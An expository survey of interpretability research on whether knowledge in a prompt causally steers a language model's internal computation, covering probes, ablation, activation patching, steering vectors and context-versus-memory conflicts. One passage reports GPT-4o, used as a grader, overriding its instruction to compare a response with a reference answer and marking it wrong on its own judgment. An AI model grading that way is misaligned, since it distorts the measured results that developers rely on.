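# Whether knowledge placed in a prompt steers a language model's internal reasoning

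## What it means for text in a prompt to steer a model's reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, called the prompt, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, adds one piece to the passage, and repeats. In everyday use, the prompt contains much more than a question. For example, a shop's chatbot receives the shop's policies along with the customer's message, and a coding agent receives source files and notes from its earlier sessions. This text changes the model's answers for as long as it stays in the prompt, but it doesn't change the model's stored numbers, which were set during training. Researchers call such a change of behavior in-context learning.

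Injected knowledge is anything added to a prompt to inform the answer, such as facts, worked examples, documents, hints or notes. Parametric knowledge is what a model stored during training in its parameters, which are billions of numbers. People can read injected knowledge directly, which they cannot do with parametric knowledge. However, the prompt alone does not show whether the model's computation used a given sentence, ignored it, or would have reached the same answer without it. An AI agent whose memory is a file of written notes may therefore seem more interpretable than it is.

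### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the design as a set of components that share one channel. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the model's layers revise it one after another. Each layer adds two things:

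stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added to it. This makes many experiments on model internals possible, because a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

Attention heads produce the attention output by moving information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted blend of information from them to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to expand it, applies a simple nonlinear function, then multiplies by another matrix to shrink it back. The survey roughly describes heads as routing information, and MLP layers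 as transforming it and often retrieving facts. Because MLP layers never mix positions, a sentence early in the prompt can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from it to later positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

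The matrices in all these steps are the weights. Training sets them, and they are the same for every prompt. The vectors they produce on a particular prompt are the activations. Injected knowledge enters a run as activations. Parametric knowledge is stored in the weights and can affect an answer only when some layer writes it into the residual stream, where it mixes with the injected knowledge. If the stream at the last position favors the word "yes", the vector has no label showing whether that came from the shop's policy or from thousands of other return policies in the training data.

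Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model adds each token to the text it is processing and uses it to compute the next one, so the chain of thought is both output and input. People can read it as easily as the prompt, and they have the same reason to ask what effect it had.

### Four questions about one sentence

When someone asks whether a model "used" a sentence in its prompt, they may have any of four questions in mind.

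1. Is the text in the prompt?
2. Do the model's activations encode its content, so that an outside observer could recover it from them?
3. Does that content cause the answer?
4. Does the model say so, in its answer or its chain of thought?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. We can check whether the text is in the prompt by reading it, but the other questions require experiments. Most disputes in this area arise when someone treats evidence of encoding as evidence of causation.

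In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable for a particular context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise, they call it inert for that context, even if an observer can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

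An encoding can be deployable for one task and inert for another. For example, a model might use its encoding of a 45-day refund limit when a user asks what the limit is, but not when the user asks whether they can return a particular kettle. Lepori and colleagues observed roughly this pattern when models had to infer a map from a list of words.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of a model encoding information without using it. The prompts assign a value to a name (KEY1 is apple), add meaningless filler, assign another value to another name (KEY2 is banana), add more filler, and then ask for KEY1. With stretches of 256 filler tokens, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong value. On those failures, a simple classifier trained on the final layer's activations recovered the right value 74 percent of the time, against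 about 2 percent by chance. Only the scoring of the vocabulary comes after that layer, so information about the right value had passed through almost the whole network in a form that the scoring step did not turn into the answer. Restating the correct value near the question fixed most such failures. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised the same model's score from 0 right answers out of 400 to 399.

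A model's stated reasons are separate from whether the prompt steered its reasoning. A model can quote the refund policy in its chain of thought and then give the answer it would have given without it, or follow the policy without ever mentioning it. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between written chains of thought and hidden representations is hard to determine, and that they do not know how writing out a chain of thought helps when it does.

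### Changing the refund limit

Suppose a shop's prompt states that customers may return goods within 45 days of purchase. A customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought 40 days ago, and the model answers yes. This answer fits the rule, but the model might well have given it without the rule. We can test whether the answer depends on the rule by running the model again with 45 changed to 30 and every other word the same, which makes the correct answer no.

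If the model's answer changes to no, and does so consistently over repeated runs, then the answer depended on the number. This test requires no access to the model's internals, but it does not show how the model used the number. The model may have compared 40 with 30, or it may have relied on a loose association, learned from its training text, between 30-day windows and refusals. Testing limits of 39 and 41 days, and purchases of many different ages, would help distinguish these explanations, because a loose association is unlikely to produce an answer that changes exactly where the arithmetic requires. Even perfect results on such tests would not show which attention heads carried the number forward or where in the network the comparison took place.

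If the answer stays yes, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the rule and relied on parametric knowledge or a trained habit of agreeing with customers. But if the prompt also contains last month's service log, in which an employee accepted a return after 40 days, the model could have answered yes because of the rule when the limit was 45 days and because of the log when it was 30. The test would then fail to detect that the model used the rule in the first run.

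Engineers call this arrangement an OR gate. Either support is enough, so removing only one changes nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point about components inside a model, where a backup can take over from a part that an experimenter has disabled. In the shop's case, one could delete the log and repeat the edit, but if the second support lies in the weights, deleting text from the prompt won't remove it.

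The choice of edit also matters. Raising the limit from 45 to 60 leaves the correct answer at yes, so a model that follows the rule and one that ignores it would both still answer yes.

### How readable text misleads

Someone who sees an answer that fits the prompt may wrongly conclude that the prompt steered the model, when in fact the model ignored it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims about the colors of things such as grass and varied only how firmly the prompt stated them. The open model Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence with the false color in 90 percent of cases when the prompt asserted that the grass was definitely purple, but in only 14 percent when the prompt reported this as an unverified rumor. Discounting a rumor is sensible, but the claim was equally legible in both prompts, so a reader could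 not judge from its legibility how much it would influence the model. Instructions do not fully control this influence either. In *Task Matters* (2025), even on tasks that call for using only the passage, every model did better when the passage agreed with its parametric knowledge than when it did not.

The text may also repeat what the model already knows. If the shop's rule had been very common, a model could have answered correctly without it, and a reader would have credited the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) estimates the size of this effect by pairing documents about real subjects with matched documents about invented ones. A model that relied only on the document should do equally well on both. On extractive questions, whose answers are stated in the document, all nine models were less accurate on the invented versions, six of them significantly so. The drop shows that familiarity with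 a subject helps models even on questions that seem to require only reading. It does not show that the models copied remembered answers, since familiar material might also be easier to process.

Text in a prompt may also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. Average accuracy hardly moved for most models, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it shifted by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. But these averages hid larger gains and losses on individual questions, which canceled out. For one model on one benchmark, the average size of the change per question, whether gain or loss, reached 13.6 points after correcting for random sampling. In the worst case, the hardest-hit tenth of questions lost 53.2 points. The affected questions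 also differed from model to model, with a mean correlation of 0.00 on one of the benchmarks. In the refund test, then, a single answer that flips after an edit may have flipped just because the prompt changed at all. Ruling that out takes a control edit of similar size that should make no difference.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes such a control. In its setting, a model that reads several attempted solutions to a problem before answering does worse than when it solves the problem afresh. Much of this loss remained when the experimenters swapped in solutions of similar length to unrelated problems, which suggests that bad ideas in the attempts were not the only cause. The mere presence of other text may not explain all of the remaining loss, because 104 of the 192 wrong answers in that condition matched an answer that the prompt had displayed for some other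 problem, and the model may have copied some of them. Format can matter in a similar way. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) lays out a way to isolate its effect, in which the same false assertion appears in the same place with the same answer options, and only the label in front of it changes, for instance to "Example:".

### What the basic tools can establish

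The refund test is an example of input perturbation, in which researchers delete, replace or contradict part of the prompt and observe how the answer changes. This method works on any model, including commercial ones accessible only through an interface, and can show that the answer depends on that part. Removing only the content is difficult, because deleting a line also changes the prompt's length and layout. Karim and colleagues kept the line and its punctuation but replaced the value with the word REDACTED. They acknowledge that this is not neutral, since the placeholder indicates that evidence is missing, and they suggest trying several kinds of removal and trusting only conclusions that hold under all of them. Input-attribution methods score each part of the prompt for its influence on the output. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations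 of the same prediction, and that none of the scores shows how the model processed the text.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, one could run thousands of refund prompts with different limits, record the activations at the last position, and train a probe to predict the limit. If it succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the activations encode the limit. However, a powerful enough probe may memorize the labels, so researchers also train it on random labels and report the difference in accuracy. A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it finds, since activations contain information that no later layer uses. A variant called amnesic probing tests this by deleting the direction that the probe found and observing the model's behavior. If the behavior gets worse, the information probably mattered,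 but if it does not, the model may have used a second copy of the information. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for that probe.

The logit lens is a quicker way of reading activations and needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end, which gives a ranking of words as if the computation had stopped there. On the refund prompt, it might show "yes" leading through the middle layers and "no" overtaking it near the top, which would be a useful hint about where to look. But middle layers may arrange information differently from the last one, so a blank or garbled reading means little. A successor called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it risks predicting the final answer too well and skipping the intermediate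 steps. Both methods show what an observer can recover from the activations, but they don't test whether the model used it.

Ablation intervenes on the model by replacing a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and the experimenter records how the model's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning to a network. If ablating one head makes the model disregard the refund limit, that head probably mattered to the answer, though an unnatural value can itself disrupt the model. A small effect is much harder to interpret, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another increased its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda's summary, this restored about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so a simple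 ablation would measure only the remaining 30 percent.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on in such cases. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They reduced the signal in those neurons gradually, whereas an ordinary ablation tests a single setting. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded nearly in a straight line, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Most of these, 52, oppose the key neurons, and on this account they do so all the time. Deleting a key neuron reduces that opposition, which looks like repair. On either account, removing a component that matters a great deal to an answer can have only a modest effect.

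Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with a realistic alternative. A researcher runs the model on the 45-day prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the 30-day prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of one head at the last position, with the saved one. The researcher then repeats this for other places in the model. If overwriting the activation at one place moves the answer from no toward yes, that place carries information about the limit that the rest of the model uses.

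Copying an activation from a run that shows a behavior into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. If the behavior requires two components together, the first test misses them, because restoring either one alone does nothing. The second test misses components when either one would be enough, because the behavior survives breaking just one.

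Patching also finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. It misses those that register the message as a refund question, because they do the same thing in both runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that patching may show no effect because the saved value does not fit the run it is inserted into, or because the behavior depends on a pattern spread over many activations. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions. A convincing case shows that patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, and both effects hold on new prompts.

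Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behavior one way. Researchers usually compute the vector by averaging the activations over prompts of one kind and subtracting the average over prompts of another kind. They then add a multiple of it during a run. Shih and colleagues built such a vector from true claims, some worded firmly and others weakly. Adding four times the vector to the rumor prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14 to 76 percent, far more than a random vector of the same size did. So the direction can control the choice between context and memory. This doesn't establish that the model relies on the direction without steering, since a large push may work through pathways that the model does not normally use.

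Shih and colleagues took matched pairs of firm and weak prompts and, at eight layers, swapped the two prompts' naturally occurring values along the direction. The swap narrowed the gap in behavior between the prompts by 68 percent in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo, while swaps along random directions barely changed it. If the direction carried the whole effect, the swap would have reversed the gap, a change of 200 percent, so the direction accounts for about a third of the effect in Qwen and less in the other two models.

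They also took a direction learned from facts about states and applied it to facts about countries, and the reverse. The transferred directions separated firm from weak wording almost perfectly in every layer. But intervening along them at any single layer shifted the model's choices by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the wording shifted them by 45 to 49. Editing one layer at a time may explain part of this gap, since it also had a smaller effect in the color experiments.

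## A stated fact that contradicts what the model learned in training

Suppose a prompt says "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. A model that answers Warsaw drew on parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, while one that answers London drew on the prompt. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. It is convenient to study because a one-word answer shows which source the model used, which isn't possible when the two sources agree. Neither answer is always better, since the user may be correcting an outdated fact, writing fiction, or trying to mislead the model.

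If a prompt says that Poland's capital is London and the model answers London, the prompt overrode the model's memory only if the model had learned that the capital is Warsaw. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) checked this in *Memory vs. Context?* by asking for the same facts with no false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models (an open family from the research group EleutherAI) never named the right author of a book, so a false author in the prompt did not conflict with anything they recalled. Capitals are a fairer test because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 percent or more of them.

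### Separate heads for memory and context

Early work looked for parts of a model that push toward the learned answer or the stated one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired every country with every wrong capital, which gave 62,992 prompts, and ran them through GPT-2 and Pythia models. They measured each attention head's contribution by applying the logit lens to its output alone and comparing the scores for the true and stated capitals. They used "memory heads" for those that consistently favored the true capital and "in-context heads" for those that consistently favored the stated one.

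They then rescaled single heads. Pythia-1.4B originally gave the in-context answer to 26 percent of the prompts and the memorized answer to 43 percent. Multiplying the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7 raised the in-context share to 86.2 percent and reduced the memorized share to 4 percent. This goes further than switching the head off, because a negative multiplier makes the head subtract much of what it would normally add. Amplifying the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of memorized answers only to 50 percent.

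This head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and it did not act as a general switch between memory and context. On a broader set of facts about products, people and dates, the same rescaling reduced both memorized and in-context answers and produced more answers that were neither.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) traced the order in which information reaches the prompt's last position, where the model produces its answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues stopped that position in GPT-2 XL from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. The question's relation ("capital of") and its subject mattered in earlier layers, and the false statement mattered in later layers.

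The false statement supported both the false answer and the true one. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the true capital more likely, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the true capital less likely. The mention of Poland apparently helps the model retrieve Warsaw, even in a sentence that gives London as the capital. Deleting the whole sentence therefore removes a memory cue along with the false claim.

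Jin and colleagues also found memory heads and context heads, and proposed that they play mutually exclusive roles when the prompt conflicts with memory. Their method, PH3, removes the heads that work against the desired source. Averaged over eight models on the capitals task, removing context heads raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and removing memory heads raised the share of in-context answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Written instructions were much less reliable in these older models. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory lowered its share of memorized answers from 59.2 to 12.5 percent.

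### Heads that serve both sources

The same head can favor memory in one prompt and context in another, depending on how the prompt presents the false fact, so the roles are not exclusive. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a bare false sentence with a fluent paragraph of invented evidence for the same claim. In the small open model Gemma-2b, the paper identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the in-context answer when the prompt contained only the bare sentence. When the prompt contained the paragraph, removing two of these heads instead lowered that probability, by 13 and 17 percentage points.

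A further problem was that the effects of removing individual heads did not add up when several were removed together. With the paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the memorized answer was 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing any one of the ten alone had also raised it.

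Li and colleagues explain both results with a toy transformer that has two layers and one head in each. It must recall learned facts, and it must also copy by the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A," which researchers call induction. The first head marks each position with the word that came before it. The second head can then attend to the word that followed the earlier occurrence of A, and copy it. But the same head also attends to the subject of the fact, and writes the answer it learned for that subject. When a prompt invites both, the memorized answer wins if

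exp(*C*₁) × *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) × *C*₄

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it writes the copied answer and the memorized one. The exponentials appear because attention exponentiates scores to turn them into weights. In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a head, so the second head is not inherently a memory head or a context head.

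Suppose the model gives the copied answer and an experimenter wants the memorized one. Two heads each look like context heads when tested alone. But once the first is removed, the second no longer has the marks it needs for copying and starts to write the memorized answer. Removing the second head as well deletes the answer the experimenter wanted.

Their method, JUICE ("Just Run Twice"), is designed to avoid this. Using only four examples, it selects a few heads whose rescaling helps, or at least does no harm, under every type of conflict. It runs the model once without changes and saves the outputs of those heads. It then runs the model again and adds a scaled copy of the saved outputs, with a negative scale if the aim is to cancel them. In the toy model, the second head outputs the copied answer in the first run and the memorized answer in the second, so subtracting the saved output removes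 the copied answer and leaves the memorized one.

In Gemma-2b, across six kinds of fact, JUICE raised the share of correct memorized answers from 11.3 to 75.3 percent when the prompt contained a bare false sentence, and from 0.2 to 73.4 percent when it contained a false paragraph. A version that made its changes in a single run reached 59.4 percent on sentences and 52.7 percent on paragraphs. In Llama 2 7B, PH3 nearly matched JUICE on sentences (82.0 against 82.5 percent) but did much worse on paragraphs (54.5 against 83.0 percent), as one would expect if attention heads change roles between the two kinds of prompt.

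These results show that a persuasive paragraph does not destroy the model's ability to produce the true answer, even when the model almost never gives it. But the true answer may not have been present in the activations all along, since in the toy model the second head retrieves it only after the intervention has canceled the copying.

### Size, training and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment with 47,299 capital prompts and 31 models from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3. As the earlier study had suggested, larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for capitals and 0.53 across six kinds of fact. The trend varied between families, though. For capitals, the correlation was 0.90 in the base versions of Qwen3 but only 0.14 in the versions with post-training, the further training that turns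 a text predictor into an assistant.

Post-training had no consistent effect. On capitals, it lowered the share of memorized answers by 10.0 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and by 13.8 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41.4 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. All the models received plain text without chat formatting and could write only ten tokens, so the figures may not carry over to a chat assistant that reasons before it answers.

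Yu and colleagues had also found that models were more likely to give the memorized capital for countries that appear often in training text. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed this in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that these two models may have seen so much text that they know even rare countries well, or that the study's estimate of word frequency may not match the models' training data. A simpler explanation may be that the two models almost never gave the memorized answer to the standard question (0.0 and 2.1 percent of a 2,000-prompt sample), so there was little variation for frequency to predict.

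Changing the wording reversed this behavior. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of the question, Qwen3-14B's share of memorized answers rose from 0.0 to 95.0 percent, so the model had clearly retained the capitals. The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording, but its results for individual models support 95.

Unrelated text could matter nearly as much. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of in-context answers rose from 29 to 93 percent when 128 tokens about plant cells separated the false statement from the question. When the same passage came before the false statement, leaving the statement right next to the question, the share was only about 41 percent. If the model simply preferred recent text, the reverse would be expected. The same filler had the opposite effect in other model families, lowering the share by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B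 and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. So padding a prompt with neutral text to control for length can itself change whether the model follows the prompt or its training.

Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the statement to say that the capital is *not* London. This cut the share of in-context answers by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B but made little difference in Pythia-160M, the smallest model of that family they tested. The smaller model seems to have repeated a city it had just processed, regardless of what the sentence said about it. If a model still answers London when told that the capital is not London, then the same answer to the original statement is weak evidence that it used the claim.

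They applied the logit lens to every layer to see where the two answers separate. In all four families, a clear gap between London and Warsaw appeared only in the second half of the network. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that late attention heads bring the competing answers to the last position. But earlier layers may already determine the answer in a form that the logit lens cannot detect.

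### Why studies disagree about which source wins

The effect of wording may help explain why published studies reach opposite conclusions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) opens with two of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their memorized answers about 47 percent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that models followed the context about 96 percent of the time. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, but the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference in coherence. That is plausible, and Li and colleagues' paragraphs had a similar effect, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

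He proposes that experiments have mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees a single document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model states its own answer before it sees the document, and the strength of its memory matters most. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

He tested this on five models with 450 questions. When a false sentence simply preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the conversation already contained the model's own correct or incorrect answer, these figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. The subject's popularity now mattered too, and Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer for 84.6 percent of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8 percent of the most popular. The prompt in this condition also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may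 account for some of the change.

The task had a larger effect. Given the same false sentences, all five models almost always followed the context when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

*Task Matters* shows that the plausibility of a passage affects how well models obey an instruction to answer from memory. On such questions, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its memory. Its score fell to 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted its memory plausibly, but only to 71.8 percent when the contradiction was implausible. On tasks that required only copying a sentence from the passage, contradictions did little harm. How easily models appear to be misled therefore depends on which kind of task a study uses.

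Conflicts also matter when models grade responses. *Task Matters* describes a case in which GPT-4o had to compare a response with a reference answer. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes." The response agreed, but it repeated absurd remedies from its source passage, including motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions were to compare the response with the reference. Many developers use models as graders, so a grader's parametric knowledge can distort the measured results of other models.

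### Steering between copying and recall

The outcome depends on many features of a prompt, which may all act through a common signal inside the model. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) looked for such a signal, a steering vector they called the arbitration vector.

1. They took facts from 27 relations, such as the continent on which a place lies, and chose a false answer for each. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one false answer was Dublin.
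2. They put the false answer into two short sentences. The relevant sentence said that, according to records, Elkhorn Ridge lies on the continent of Dublin. The irrelevant one mentioned Dublin's rainy gardening season.
3. They ran a model on both kinds of sentence and recorded its activations at one layer, at the tokens of the false answer. They also tried the tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt.
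4. They averaged the activations for each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other.

In symbols, for layer ℓ and token location *k*,

**v**(ℓ, *k*) = mean activation for irrelevant sentences − mean activation for relevant sentences

During a new run, they added a multiple of this vector at the chosen tokens and left all other positions alone:

new **h** = **h** + α**v**

A positive α makes the activation at the false answer more like that of a word mentioned in passing, which should favor recall. A negative α makes a passing mention more like a direct answer to the question, which should favor copying.

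They tested Google's small models Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The first test used prompts with an authoritative false sentence, on which the models almost never gave the true answer. Adding the vector with α = 30 at the tokens of the false answer restored many true answers. On questions from the PopQA dataset, exact matches with the true answer peaked at 66 percent in Gemma2-2B, about 74 percent in T5Gemma-2B and 25 percent in OLMo-2.

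In the opposite test, the prompt mentioned the false answer only vaguely, for example as an entry in official logs, and the models normally ignored it. With α = −3, exact matches with the false answer peaked at 34 percent in Gemma2-2B and 15 percent in OLMo-2. For T5Gemma-2B, the paper gives 46 percent in one place and 54 percent in another.

The paper's subtitle is "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall." Inducing copying took a tenth of the scaling, worked at any of the three token locations, and barely affected the fluency of the output, although the peak scores were higher for restoring recall. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the output markedly less fluent. At the other two locations, the push toward recall reduced copying without bringing back the true answer, so the model often gave neither.

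Farahani and colleagues also measured how attention in Gemma2-2B shifted after they pushed the model toward recall at the false answer. In the later layers, attention moved from the false answer to the question's subject, and the true answer then overtook the false one. They call this jamming. It fits Jin and colleagues' earlier finding that the model retrieves the memorized fact at the subject.

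The wording of the prompts may partly explain the asymmetry. Every prompt included an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there, and otherwise to use internal knowledge. Pushing the model toward recall therefore went against the instruction, while pushing it toward copying was consistent with it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the boundary they measured. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to ignore the context would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

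### Other ways of controlling the choice

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to control which source the model uses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts, each containing a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to follow the passage or to ignore it. They then copied attention outputs between prompts that differed only in this instruction. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 reliably switched the answer, but the in-context answer became likely only after layer 24. So the model selected a source well before its answer was readable, a possibility the logit lens results left open.

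They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried the choice. They trained a vector **u**, of length one, so that replacing a prompt's component along **u** with the component from its partner prompt would switch the answer. To use it as a control, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed number *c*:

new **h** = **h** − (component of **h** along **u**) + *c***u**

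With *c* = 6 the model should follow the passage, and with *c* = −6 it should answer from memory. A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83 percent, compared with 95 percent when it had the written instruction instead. With the same direction, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73 percent without fine-tuning. The base model scored zero without examples but did well with ten worked examples in the prompt.

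Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a different approach, which Farahani and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. They looked for features that correlated with whether the model relied on the context or its memory, then changed those features to push it toward one or the other. The autoencoder could in principle split a mixed signal into more interpretable parts. But correlation only identifies candidate features, and changing many features together doesn't show what each one contributes.

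Some researchers have looked for individual neurons that control whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Entropy neurons, in the last MLP layer, affect how spread out the final probabilities are while hardly changing the ranking of the words. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, propose that these neurons suppress copying from the context. When they replaced the activity of 12 entropy neurons in the small model Phi-1.5 with its average, the source of the answer changed more often than it did for about 99 percent of random sets of neurons, but the changes were rare. Only 0.4 percent of memorized answers became in-context answers, compared with 0.2 percent for random sets. Most of the effect was on answers that had matched neither source, 2.5 percent of which became in-context answers. Entropy neurons may help limit copying, but these results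 suggest that other components determine nearly all of the choice.

### Whether the model normally uses these controls

Changing the answer with a steering vector doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction. One useful check is to compare the size of the shift with differences that occur naturally. The arbitration vector is the average difference between activations for irrelevant and relevant sentences, so α = 1 roughly matches the natural difference. Farahani and colleagues found that a shift of this size was too weak to steer the output. They needed three times the natural difference to induce copying and thirty times to restore recall.

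The model may still use the direction. The signal may normally be present in many layers at once, in which case a push in one layer would have to be larger to make up for the others. But a push thirty times larger than the natural difference may also work by damaging the representation of the false answer, so that attention can't retrieve anything useful from it. The loss of fluency is consistent with such damage.

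The evidence from Minder and colleagues is stronger, because they trained their direction by swapping values that the model had produced itself. They also measured those values without intervening, and found that versions of the model that followed the instruction better had values further apart for the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. These models probably use something close to this direction when the prompt tells them which source to follow.

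The prompt about Poland, however, contains no such instruction. The direction can still steer a model on prompts of this kind, which shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the false statement, the filler text or the phrase "Of course" normally acts through it. Minder and colleagues also found that their control worked better when the model could copy the answer from the passage than when it had to reason further from it.

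Qwen3-14B would be a good model for testing this, because a change of wording raised its share of memorized answers from almost zero to 95 percent. One could find the corresponding direction in the model, record the values it naturally takes under each wording, and swap them, as Shih and colleagues did with firm and weak claims. If the choice of answer normally depends on that direction, the swap should reverse most of the difference in the answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest repeating the test with a persuasive paragraph instead of the bare sentence, because the heads that write to such a direction may change roles between the two.

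## Worked examples that define a task

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually answer "dirty", even though the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. The word "dirty" is not in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it the way it can copy "London" from a false statement about Poland. The two example pairs define the task, and the antonym comes from the model's parametric knowledge.

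The model might learn a new rule from the example pairs, or it might only use them to identify which of the tasks it learned in training to perform. A reader can't tell from the pairs which happened.

### How much the labels matter

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models need correct answers in their examples. It gave six models 16 examples each of various classification and multiple-choice tasks, then replaced the answer in each example, called its label, with one chosen at random. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Even examples with only wrong labels did better than no examples, although they lowered GPT-J's classification scores by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels.

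Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and how to format a reply, and that the models learned little about the rule from them.

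Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) later limited this conclusion in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They measured the probabilities that models gave to the labels, which are more sensitive than accuracy. Wherever correct examples had helped, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. The harm grew with the number of examples and was larger in larger models, and the earlier study had used 16 examples and only one model above 20 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues also asked models which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that no model could have met in training. Llama 2 models did better than chance, so examples can teach a new association.

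Flipped labels can show whether a model would follow a rule that contradicts its training, which random labels cannot do because they contain no rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped "positive" and "negative" in every example but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score far below 50 percent. On average over several such tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, while small models hardly changed. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

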